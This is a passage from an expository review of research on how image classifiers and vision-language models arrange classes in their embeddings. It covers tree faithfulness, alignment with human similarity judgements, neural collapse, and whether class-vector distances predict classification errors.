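Image centroids classify better than text centroids, but text centroids usually give more human-like trees. The average gap in accuracy is 22 percentage points, but most of it comes from CUB, where text descriptions are nearly useless for telling 200 bird species apart. On the other three datasets, the gap averages about 7 points. Image centroids also have an advantage because they are averages of labelled photographs, and the test items are photographs too. The text trees' lead in consistency is statistically significant but very small, at 0.015 with a spread of 0.032.

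The two encoders of a single model also give very different trees, even though training pulled each picture towards its caption, which might have been expected to make the trees similar. Schwalbe and colleagues counted the deletions, insertions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other, on a scale where 1 means deleting the whole tree and building the other from scratch. The averages for the 13 models ran from 0.56 to 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes score about 0.54. The comparison is rough because the averages include datasets with far fewer classes.

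Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against plausibility. Over 156 combinations of model, dataset and type of centroid, accuracy correlated with consistency at −0.46 on SUMO, −0.30 on Yago and −0.22 on OpenCyc. But these figures mix the datasets, which could produce a negative correlation without any trade-off within a model. CIFAR-10 is the easiest dataset and has low consistency. CUB's text centroids are almost always wrong, but its consistency is high, probably because almost any group of birds falls under "bird".

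Comparing whole models gives little support for the trade-off. The larger-input version of SigLIP has the highest average accuracy, 80%, and the highest consistency on SUMO and Yago. Schwalbe and colleagues note that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its plausibility, and a second measure of agreement with Yago rises with accuracy (0.39). The evidence for a trade-off is stronger for the choice between image and text centroids than for the choice of model.

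### Does the tree reproduce the model's answers?

A tree can look sensible but have little to do with how the model classifies. One way to check is to classify pictures with the tree. The program starts at the root with a picture's embedding, moves at each fork to the branch with the closest embedding, and stops when it reaches a class. Schwalbe and colleagues divide the accuracy of this procedure by the model's usual accuracy and call the result faithfulness.

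Averaged over models and types of centroid, faithfulness was 94% on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100, 37% on CUB and 26% on ImageNet. Average ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.5% to 18%. The text trees did worst, although they were more human-like than the image trees. On ImageNet they kept only about 6% of the usual accuracy, compared with 38% for the image trees.

The depth of the trees explains part of the loss. The deepest path in an ImageNet tree had 51 forks on average. If each decision were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the program would reach the correct class at the end of such a path only about 21% of the time. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore let it stop early when no branch was similar enough, so it could answer "vehicle" without guessing which kind. On the three larger datasets, this brought its answers closer to the last correct fork, but no closer to the true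 class as measured in SUMO.

Faithfulness in this sense is also weaker than it sounds, because it is based on comparing two accuracies rather than individual answers. Two procedures could each be right on 80% of pictures and still disagree on 40% of them if they made their mistakes on different pictures. Counting how often their answers match would be a more direct test.

In *NBDT* (2020), Wan, Dunlap and colleagues had already tried this with label-trained classifiers. Their neural-backed decision tree keeps the feature extractor and replaces the usual decision with a tree built from the head's class vectors. Each group's vector is the average of the class vectors below it, and a branch's score is the dot product of its vector with the embedding.

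They used the tree in two ways. In hard inference, the program takes the higher-scoring branch at each fork and can't recover from a wrong choice. In soft inference, it turns the scores at every fork into probabilities, multiplies them along each path, and picks the class with the highest product. Confident decisions further down the tree can then outweigh an uncertain one near the root. The table shows accuracies for one network design, ResNet18. TinyImageNet has 200 classes from ImageNet.

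| Dataset | Usual head | Tree, hard | Tree, soft | Tree, soft, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 61.9% | 77.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.1% | 39.6% | 45.5% | 63.8–64.2% |

With ten classes, the tree loses almost no accuracy. With 100 or 200, it loses 14 to 19 points, even with soft inference. Wan and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by retraining the network with an added penalty for wrong probabilities in the tree. The retrained tree describes a new network, however, so only the figures from before retraining apply to explaining a classifier already in use.

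Accuracy can rule out some trees, but even a tree that reproduced every answer might not reflect how the network decides. In the four-picture classifier, a tree that first separates animals from vehicles gives the same answers as the head for every embedding, ties aside. So does the tree that pairs the cat with the car and the dog with the lorry. A third tree, which pairs the cat with the lorry and the dog with the car, fails under hard inference because both groups have the average vector (0, 0), so the first fork is always a tie. Under soft inference, it also gives the head's answer every time. For the cat picture, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.500 and "dog" 0.499.

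### Do the names of the groups hold up?

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the names given to groups predict how the network sorts unfamiliar classes. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 whose first fork appeared to separate animals from vehicles and gave it pictures from CIFAR-100 classes that it had never seen. Between 80% and 95% went to the expected side, so the names for this fork predicted the network's behavior well.

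When Wan and colleagues tested photographs of seashores, which contain no vehicle, 88% ended up in the branch they describe as vehicles with a blue context. Ships in the training pictures are usually on water, so the branch responds partly to the background. Some groups in their CIFAR-100 tree fit labels such as "cylindrical" or "blue background" better than any noun in WordNet.

The groups also vary between networks. A network with 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 separated all the animals from all the vehicles, while a smaller one with 93.6% accuracy grouped frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues believe that more accurate networks have more sensible trees, which is the reverse of the trade-off in vision-language models. Two networks are too few to settle whether they are right, but the smaller one shows that a classifier can be more than 90% accurate with groups that make little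 sense to a person.

People find such trees persuasive. In one survey, participants saw badly blurred pictures and two conflicting predictions, one explained by a path through the tree and the other by a heat map of important pixels. They agreed with the tree in 52% of 600 responses, although it was right for only 30% of the pictures. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but it could equally mean that people trust the tree too much. In another of their surveys, the trees helped people spot errors. Participants picked out the misclassified picture in 237 of 600 responses when they had the path, and in 87 of 600 when they had heat maps.

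A different approach avoids implausible groups by starting from a human hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) take a tree such as WordNet and give each concept an embedding from a vision-language model. They describe a picture of a cat as a sum of steps down the tree: the animal vector, plus the difference between mammal and animal, plus the difference between cat and mammal. The explanation is the path from the root to the class. Nguyen and colleagues report that this recovers the right concepts more often than methods without a hierarchy, while classification accuracy stays competitive, and that embeddings in vision-language models fit the geometry the method needs. But since the method allows only paths through the chosen tree, a sensible path is not evidence that the same hierarchy would have emerged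 in the model without it.

### Comparing distances with human judgements

Ordinary people may not group things the way a scholar's ontology does. To compare an embedding with people's judgements, researchers often use representational similarity analysis (RSA). They choose a set of items and make two tables of the similarity between every pair, one from the embedding and one from people's judgements. They then correlate the two tables, counting each pair once. The embedding and the human data can have different formats because RSA compares only the relations between items.

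The four pictures form six pairs. Suppose a volunteer rates the difference between cat and dog as 2 out of 10, between car and lorry as 3, and between each of the other pairs as 9. The correlation between these ratings and the distances in the embedding is above 0.99. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the embedding's first entry, which has no effect on the choice between cat and dog. A high RSA score can therefore provide very little information about a classifier's finer decisions.

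Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used RSA and then looked for what explained the score. The human data were 4.7 million choices in an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. The pictures showed 1,854 kinds of object. They simulated 20 million such choices for VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. In each set of three pictures, they paired the two whose embeddings had the largest dot product and counted the third as the odd one out.

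The researchers reduced each set of choices to a short list of dimensions, which are properties on which every picture has a weight of zero or more. There were 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's. In a representational similarity analysis (RSA), the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, so the network's groups moderately resemble human ones.

Two raters sorted the dimensions into semantic ones (such as "food-related"), visual ones (such as "round" or "green") and mixtures of the two, without knowing which came from people and which from VGG-16. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in two other networks trained on labels, in Barlow Twins, which learns from pictures without labels, and in CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions. The bias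 was smaller in CLIP, so learning from captions may reduce the bias but does not remove it.

Even dimensions that appeared to match often differed in detail. One of the network's dimensions corresponded to the human "animal" dimension, but it had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh, possibly because cages often appear in photographs of animals. Mahner and colleagues had earlier examined the network's dimensions with heat maps and synthesised feature images, and both had seemed to confirm the names that people gave them. They found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures with a high value in one system and a low value in the other.

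### Fine distinctions and broad ones

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues asked at which levels of the category hierarchy networks and people disagree. They had 473 people choose the odd one out in three kinds of image triplet. Some triplets had one picture from a different class than the other two, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some mixed broadly different categories. Random guessing would match the majority's choice a third of the time.

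Networks trained on labels did well on class boundaries. The best one matched people's majority choice 93.7% of the time, more often than one person matched the rest (89.2%). SigLIP, the vision-language model, matched it 82% of the time, and a model trained to write captions matched it 70.4% of the time.

On broad categories, by contrast, the label-trained classifier ViT-B, a standard design, did worst. It matched the majority choice only 36.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. DINOv2, a self-supervised model (one trained on images without labels), did best of the unmodified models at 57.4%. People matched each other on these triplets 61.9% of the time. On fine distinctions, ViT-B scored 46%, DINOv2 57.7% and its predecessor DINOv1 62.9%, close to the human figure of 65.9%.

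In ViT-B's embedding, lizards lay near some plants and fruits, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The DeCAF map can still show clear broad groups because a picture's nearest neighbours there can come from its own class or a similar one, whereas the broad triplets contain no such easy pairs.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well its representations matched human judgements, while the training data and training task mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals in a fairly human way, but not royal or sports-related objects.

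The match with human categories can also depend on the layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared networks with people layer by layer, using simple shapes. The final layer always matched people best in convolutional networks, but the middle layers did in vision transformers trained on images and text. So a poor match in the last embedding doesn't prove that the network lacks human-like groups in every layer. The last embedding is still the one that matters for explaining a label-trained classifier, because it is the head's only input.

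Muttenthaler and colleagues then changed the embeddings by adjusting a vision-language model to imitate human choices, using it to generate a large set of artificial judgements, and fine-tuning other models on these. Agreement on broad categories rose to between 65.7% and 68.6% for every model, and ViT-B's embeddings of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. When a classifier had only one labelled example per class, the new embeddings improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. So human-like broad groups often help a network with new tasks, but ViT-B had learned to recognise its training classes without them.

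## Why do related classes end up close together?

A classifier's training labels contain no information about which classes resemble each other. Each label is one-hot, meaning a list with a 1 in the correct class's place and a 0 everywhere else, so the labels for any two classes are the same distance apart (√2). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, doesn't distinguish related from unrelated classes either. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a cat picture gets 0.6 for "cat", the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "dog" or to "lorry".

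Yet networks trained in this way often place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries. One body of theory explains why broad groups form early in training, but another predicts that, with enough training, all classes end up equally far apart.

### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order of learning for a very simple network. It multiplies an input x by one table of weights to get a hidden layer, which plays the part of the embedding, and multiplies that by a second table to get the output:

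output = W₂W₁x

The second layer changes how the network learns but not what it can compute, because multiplying the two tables together gives a single layer with the same outputs.

The theory starts from a table of how strongly each output goes with each input in the training data. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into separate patterns called modes. Each mode links a contrast between items (such as animals against plants) with a contrast between properties (such as moving against having roots), and has a strength, s. If the weights start small and training proceeds in small steps, the network's own version of each mode grows from a tiny initial size a₀ according to

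a(t) = s × exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where t is training time and τ sets its unit. The size stays near zero for a while, rises steeply, and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong modes come first. Each layer's weight changes depend on the other layer's weights, so a mode at first grows in proportion to its present size, like money at compound interest, and a modest difference in strength becomes a clear difference in timing. In a network with only one layer of weights, all the modes approach their final sizes at nearly the same time.

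The four pictures from earlier can serve as a small hierarchy. Suppose a network must produce three outputs. The first should be 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. The second should be 1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and 0 for both vehicles, and the third does the same for car and lorry. Each picture has its own input unit, so nothing in the inputs links the cat with the dog. The broad distinction involves four pictures and each fine one only two, which gives strengths of 1 and 0.71 when the inputs have the scale that the theory assumes. With a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

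| Training time (in units of τ) | Broad distinction learned | Fine distinctions learned | Cat–dog distance divided by cat–car distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | about 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 29% | 9% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 75% | 29% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 96% | 63% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 99% | 87% | 0.88 |
| end | 100% | 100% | 0.91 |

The last column shows the amount of semantic clustering in the hidden layer. The clustering is strongest partway through training, when the network has learned much of the difference between animals and vehicles but little of the difference between cat and dog. It then weakens but doesn't disappear.

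Saxe and colleagues found the same order using a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Animals separated from plants before bird separated from fish or tree from flower. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network had shown a very similar sequence. They also generated artificial data by letting properties mutate down the branches of an evolutionary tree, and showed that broader distinctions in such data always have greater strengths. The theory also predicts temporary errors. Partway through training, the network raises its estimate that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canary are both animals but not yet how they differ.

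However, the learning order depends on strength, not breadth as such. Saxe and colleagues describe data in which middle-level categories, such as bird and fish, differ so much from each other that they have the greatest strength, and the network learns them before the broader ones.

### With one-hot labels, the similarity must come from the images

In these examples, the hierarchy is in the targets. The theory assumes that the inputs are practically uncorrelated, and a canary is similar to a salmon because they share required outputs, such as "can move". An image classifier has the opposite arrangement, with unrelated targets and related inputs. If its inputs were also unrelated, with a separate input unit for each class, every mode would have the same strength and the network would not learn any broad distinction first.

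Photographs of cats and dogs, however, have much in common. Suppose we reverse the example, so that the three contrasts are features of the pictures (say, fur against wheels, and two finer ones) and the targets are four one-hot labels. The table of associations between inputs and outputs then has the same modes and relative strengths as before. While the weights are small, their changes depend almost entirely on this table, so the contrast between fur and wheels again starts to grow first. Later, correlations among the inputs also matter, and the formula is no longer exact. Real feature extractors are also nonlinear, so the example gives a reason to expect broad groups but can't prove that they will form.

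This also explains how a network can form a group that nobody has labelled. Saxe and colleagues calculated when a linear network can detect, amid random noise, a group of items that tend to share certain features. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a group of 40 items sharing 40 features is large enough to detect if those features are sufficiently more common inside the group than outside it. The calculation applies to any shared features, so a network could group images by a shared background as well as by shared anatomy.

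### The order in which real networks learn

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) followed AlexNet as it trained on ImageNet. After each pass through the training data (an epoch), they counted how often the network mistook each class for every other class. After one epoch, it already mostly separated natural objects from artifacts. Subgroups within these two groups emerged in the second epoch, and by the end of training most confusions were between classes in the same narrow group. The training did not use the WordNet hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes.

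Broad distinctions are easier to get right by luck, which complicates such observations. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) controlled for this by sorting the 1,000 ImageNet classes into three WordNet groups (522 kinds of artifact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others), and also into three random groups of the same sizes. They trained networks on the ordinary 1,000 labels and checked how often the predicted class fell in the right group. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 epochs, but needed 64 for the random groups. The ratio was smaller with finer groups. For 18 groups of animals, ResNet-50 took 48 epochs, against 114 for random groups. Three other network designs also learned the WordNet groups faster.

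These figures concern predictions, but Malashin and colleagues also studied the embedding. They compared the distances between classes with the number of steps between the same classes in WordNet. In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. The hypothetical four-picture network follows the same course. One reason for caution is that they measured the distances after using UMAP to reduce each embedding to ten numbers, because plain distances in the original space did not show the classes moving apart as expected. However, they report that simpler measures of distance also correlate highly with WordNet.

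The two teams disagree about where in the network the broad groups arise. Alsallakh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of individual layers and concluded that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output does. When they also trained AlexNet's lower layers to sort pictures into broad groups, the share of pictures whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. Malashin and colleagues ran similar tests on ResNet-50 and found no intermediate layer that matched the higher ones, even for broad groups. The networks differ, so both results may be right, but the ResNet-50 result is evidence against a simple account in which the first few layers recognise "animal" and later ones add the species.

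### Neural collapse: all classes equally far apart

Training can continue after a network has stopped making errors on its training pictures, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Papyan and colleagues examined this late phase and described a pattern they called neural collapse. The embeddings of each class's training pictures converge towards their centroid, and the centroids move towards a perfectly symmetrical arrangement. The centroids also align with the class vectors, and the network's predictions come to agree with the nearest-centroid rule.

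To describe the arrangement, take the average of all the class centroids and subtract it from each one. The resulting centred means add up to zero. In the ideal end state they all have the same length, which we can take as 1, and every pair has the same cosine, c. With C classes, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. Since the sum is zero, this must be zero too, so

c = −1 / (C − 1)

In this arrangement, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so cat is as far from dog as from lorry. The cosine between any two classes is −0.111 for 10 classes and about −0.001 for 1,000, where the angle is almost exactly 90 degrees.

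If the centred class means have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is the same with or without collapse. In the four-picture classifier, the cat has cosines of 0.98, −0.98 and −1 with the other three classes, which average −1/3. Collapse would make all three cosines −1/3. Semantic clustering between classes consists of differences from this average, which collapse removes. Grouping the collapsed centroids into animals and vehicles would give a silhouette score of 0.

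Theorists explain the symmetry with a model that leaves out the pictures. It assumes that training can adjust each training picture's embedding directly, as if the feature extractor could put any picture anywhere. The loss then depends only on the labels, and one-hot labels are symmetrical between classes. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, show for such a model with squared error that the class means form either the arrangement above or one in which they are all at right angles, depending on how strongly training penalises large biases in the head. Both resemble the geometry of the one-hot labels. Real networks can come close to this even when the labels are random. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with such labels as evidence that collapse can occur whatever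 the pictures are.

So a classifier can label all its training pictures correctly without any semantic arrangement of its classes. Judging from Papyan and colleagues' accuracy figures, losing the arrangement has no consistent effect on accuracy on new pictures either. Across 21 combinations of dataset and network, the median change in test accuracy between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, one network gained about 3 points, one lost 1 and one lost nearly 3. Many other things change between those epochs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of losing the arrangement.

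### How close do networks come to collapse?

The ideal end state requires special conditions. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) says the theory's assumptions include equally common classes, fewer classes than entries in the embedding, and no errors on the training data. The second condition excludes some ordinary networks. Arranging 1,000 classes at equal angles requires an embedding with at least 999 entries, and ResNet-18's has 512. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also matters, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

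Malashin and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with ResNet-152. Like Papyan and colleagues, they used 600 pictures per class and left out data augmentation, the usual practice of cropping, flipping or recolouring pictures during training. The network got nearly all its training pictures right but only 65% of the validation pictures, compared with 79% for the smaller ResNet-50 trained in the normal way. Even under these conditions, ResNet-152 moved only moderately towards collapse. When they added horizontal flips, it no longer reached 100% on the training pictures and they did not observe collapse.

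Malashin and colleagues also made two kinds of UMAP map of the collapsing network. The hierarchy seemed to have vanished completely from the map of individual pictures by the end of training, but it was still visible, though weaker, on the map of class centroids. They suggest that averaging reduces the noise enough for the remaining structure to show. They predict that a larger network, trained for longer, would collapse fully on ImageNet.

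Networks also fall well short of the limit in more recent measurements. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that scatter within classes was larger than scatter between them in most of its configurations. That puts the ratio above 1, while a ratio below 0.1 would indicate real collapse. The cosine between class vectors and class means was mostly under 0.4, but would be 1 under full collapse. In the wider networks, the angles between class means were nearly equal, which shows that one part of collapse can appear without the others.

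*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes a similar progression in models that predict the next word of a text. Early in training, the distances between classes reflect how many attributes they share, and later the distances become more equal, as in collapse. The amount of semantic clustering in an embedding may therefore depend a good deal on when training stopped. This might also explain why ViT-B matches people poorly on broad categories, but one would have to measure collapse in that model to find out.

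Collapse on the training pictures also may not extend to new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed collapse on training data but found that it did not hold on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Galanti and colleagues, as cited by Yang and colleagues, concluded that it does extend to test pictures and even to new classes. An embedding map of training pictures can therefore look much tidier than a map of the pictures the classifier is later used on.

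### Structure inside collapsed classes

Yang and colleagues separated the influence of the pictures from that of the labels by using labels that grouped dissimilar pictures together. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the standard measures, the network's embeddings collapsed into five clusters. Within each cluster, though, pictures of the same original class stayed closer together than pictures of different classes, even after 1,000 epochs.

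To find out how much of the original division survived, they used t-SNE and a simple clustering method to split each of the five clusters in two, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings with the ten reconstructed labels, and matched the reconstructed classes to the real ones in the way that gave the best score. The classifier got more than 93% of the test pictures right, about as many as the same network trained on all ten original labels. t-SNE exaggerates gaps, but this result would be very unlikely if the gaps did not correspond to real differences between the pictures.

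A cluster can collapse and still contain separable groups, because the usual measure of collapse compares the scatter within classes with the distances between them. Suppose two clusters are 20 units apart, and one of them contains a group of cats and a group of ships whose centers are 0.2 apart, each with a spread of 0.02. Relative to 20, the cluster has practically shrunk to a point, but a linear classifier can still separate the cats from the ships inside it.

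Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. Early in training, the embeddings moved towards ten clusters, in line with the visual similarity of the images, and only later towards twenty, one for each label. Even at the end, the two halves of each original class were closer to each other than to the other clusters. This is a clear case of semantic clustering between classes, because the labels did not indicate which halves belonged together.

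The pictures had less influence when the merged classes resembled each other. CIFAR-100 has 20 official groups of five related classes, and a ResNet-18 trained on these groups kept only some of the classes apart. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and it mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues formed the groups at random, the classes inside them separated much better. They take this as a sign that similarity in the network agrees well with human judgments of similarity. But crabs and lobsters also look alike, so we can't tell from this experiment whether classes mixed because they are similar in meaning or in appearance.

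Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. The structure's clarity also varied with the learning rate and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

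## Does closeness in the embedding predict a classifier's mistakes?

The head gives a reason to expect that it does. It multiplies every class vector by the same embedding, so two classes with similar vectors receive similar scores. If their biases are equal, then

score of A − score of B = (vector A − vector B) · embedding

and nearly identical vectors leave only a small gap. One would therefore expect a classifier to confuse classes whose vectors are close.

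The four-picture classifier shows why this argument is incomplete. The cat's class vector is closest to the car's, with a cosine of 0.88, yet the cat picture's second-highest score is for "dog". The picture's nearness to a mistake is the distance its embedding must move before two scores tie. This distance equals the gap between the scores divided by the length of the difference between the two class vectors. It is 4 / 4 = 1 for cat and dog, and 10 / 1 = 10 for cat and car. The cat picture is therefore closer to being misclassified as a dog than as a car, even though the cat and car vectors are more similar.

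As with the trees of classes, the mismatch should be smaller after long training, but how well either kind of closeness predicts mistakes still has to be measured.

### Which classes do networks confuse?

Alsallakh and colleagues ordered the ImageNet classes by similarity and examined the mistakes of several published networks. In more than 98% of the mistakes, the true and predicted classes were either both natural objects or both artefacts. If the two groups were equal in size, random mistakes would stay within a group only about half the time. The pattern is strong but coarse, since each group contains hundreds of classes.

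Filus and Żarski (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*. They trained six networks on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. For each mistake, they ranked the classes by how similar their vectors were to the true class's vector, then found the rank of the class the network chose. The wrong answers soon concentrated among the most similar classes and mostly stayed there as training continued.

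Late in training, however, the wrong answers shifted slightly towards less similar classes. The images one network misclassified at that stage included a dog hidden in a box, a tiny ant among larger objects, and woks and pans with doubtful labels. Filus and Żarski suggest that the network had by then stopped making the more obvious mistakes. If so, closeness predicts errors slightly less well as the network improves.

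A network's class vectors can form semantic groups before its mistakes follow those groups. After five epochs, the class vectors of ResNet-18 already formed clear groups of animals and artefacts, but its mistakes still often crossed between the two.

In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) distinguish how many similar pairs of classes a network confuses from how many of its confusions involve similar pairs. A network might have very similar vectors for two dog breeds and still tell them apart. They report that confusions match similarities better in networks whose most similar pairs share a specific WordNet category rather than a broad one. They also argue that one could infer such a network's errors from its weights without running it on any pictures. This would identify pairs of classes the network is likely to confuse, but not the individual photographs it will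 misclassify.

### Objects on backgrounds at graded distances

Counts of confusions only record the mistakes that happen to occur. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, controlled the distance between classes themselves by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. They defined the distance between classes i and j as

distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine(class vector i, class vector j)

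which runs from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. In the four-picture classifier, the cat would be 0.12 from the car and 1.88 from the dog.

They calculated these distances for ten ImageNet classifiers: five vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and combine information across them, and five convolutional networks. Because the distances vary more in some networks than in others, they put them on one scale by subtracting each network's average distance and dividing by the standard deviation of its distances. They then averaged the ten tables and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1.

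To make the backgrounds, the researchers removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with image-editing software. Each background kept the class of its missing object, so a room with its television removed still counted as "television". They then pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes onto the backgrounds at random positions. For each background, they ranked the classes from nearest to farthest. The main experiment used 260 backgrounds and 953,862 composites to test 35 models.

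The team first tested the models on the backgrounds alone. Six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Across all 35 models, about 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class. When the team shuffled the class labels between backgrounds, this fell to 2.9%, so the real rate was 8.9 times chance.

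This is good evidence that class distance predicts where wrong answers tend to fall. But three-quarters of them fell outside the 25 nearest classes, and some of those reasonably described what was in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coast. Calling an answer a mistake is also a little odd when the object it fails to name has been removed from the picture.

When objects were pasted onto backgrounds, every model became less accurate as the distance between object and background grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower at the 25 most distant ranks than at the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. In a statistical model of individual pictures, each additional 100 ranks reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 3.7%, which adds up to about a third over the whole range. So distance predicts average accuracy well but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one picture.

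Classifiers confuse neighbouring classes, yet they recognise objects best on backgrounds from neighbouring classes. The way the classifier's head computes scores may explain this. A background that moves the embedding towards a class near the object's will usually raise the object's own score as well, whereas a background from a distant class mainly raises the scores of other classes. Bersch and colleagues likewise describe a competition between evidence from the object and evidence from the background, though their main experiment doesn't isolate this effect in the head.

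The decline is also an average over 260 backgrounds. Accuracy tended to fall with distance on 184 of them and to rise on the other 76. It mostly fell, as expected, on nature scenes, while rises were more common in rooms, streets and other human surroundings. The team doesn't know why the backgrounds differ in this way.

To check whether the pasting itself could have caused the fall, Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, including the object's size, position and outline, and found almost no relation between these properties and distance. The choice of objects mattered more. When the researchers also allowed for some cut-outs and backgrounds being harder than others, the average fall shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. It remained in all 35 models, but 9.9 points is the better estimate of the effect of distance itself.

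### Which distance makes the prediction?

If accuracy depended on how related the meanings were, other measures of relatedness should give similar results. Bersch and colleagues kept the same pictures and answers but ranked the pairings in different ways. With WordNet distances, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. With distances between CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, average accuracy fell and then rose above its starting value.

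CLIP itself was an exception, because its accuracy still declined overall with the text distances. This fits the explanation based on class vectors, because CLIP uses text embeddings as its class vectors.

The most informative comparison used the self-supervised model DINOv2. The team computed class distances from its embeddings in two ways. For the retrieval distance, they took 50 photographs per class and measured how similar each was to its closest match, or its five closest matches, in another class. For the probe distance, they trained a new linear head on the same embeddings with ImageNet labels and compared the head's class vectors. They also trained such heads on DINOv1 and on MAE, another model that learns without labels. The table shows how well each set of distances correlates with the original average over ten classifiers, and how much accuracy fell from the nearest pairings to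 the most distant.

| Source of the class distances | Correlation with original distances | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers, averaged | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| New head on DINOv1 | 0.25 | 8.1 |
| New head on DINOv2 | 0.24 | 10.2 |
| New head on MAE | 0.56 | 12.5 |
| Three new heads, averaged | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| DINOv2 retrieval, closest match | 0.43 | −2.2 |
| DINOv2 retrieval, five closest | 0.43 | −2.1 |

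The retrieval distances came from the same embeddings as the DINOv2 head and matched the original distances more closely than that head did, but they gave U-shaped curves that ended slightly above where they began. A high correlation between two tables of distances, which is what RSA measures, was therefore a poor guide to whether both would predict the same errors.

This control matters a great deal for embedding maps because a map shows which pictures lie near each other, which is much more like the retrieval distance than the distance between class vectors. The distances that predicted mistakes came from heads trained to separate the classes, so they describe how classifiers distinguish ImageNet categories. Similarity in ordinary meaning is not a substitute for them.

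This conclusion has two limits. Bersch and colleagues calculated retrieval distances only in DINOv2, which was not among the 35 models, so distances in a classifier's own embedding might still predict that classifier's errors. They also didn't compare their distances with human similarity judgements.

### Is the prediction circular?

Accuracy fell even in models whose weights were not used to compute the distances. Of the 35 models tested, eight were among the ten networks whose weights were used, and their accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points. The average fall was 17.2 points in six related networks that were not used and 13.3 points in 21 models from other families. The overlap between the networks used to compute the distances and the models tested therefore can't account for the decline.

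The team also ranked the composites by the distances from one network at a time. If a network's errors depended specifically on its own class vectors, its own distances should predict them best. For seven of the eight networks, the average fall was 11.4 points with their own distances and 11.1 with those of others, and only three of the seven had a larger fall with their own. The distances from the eighth, ResNet-101, were unusually good at predicting errors across models. They produced a fall of 24.3 points in ResNet-101 itself, compared with 10.9 using other networks' distances, but they also produced a fall of 20.5 points in the remaining 34 models.

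These checks answer the objection that the result is circular, but they make the cause of the errors less clear. A network's own class vectors predict its errors only slightly better than another network's class vectors do. This suggests a common cause, probably the ImageNet photographs and labels, which could shape both the class vectors and the errors. Even the new heads on DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE were trained on ImageNet labels, so no test in the study is independent of that dataset.

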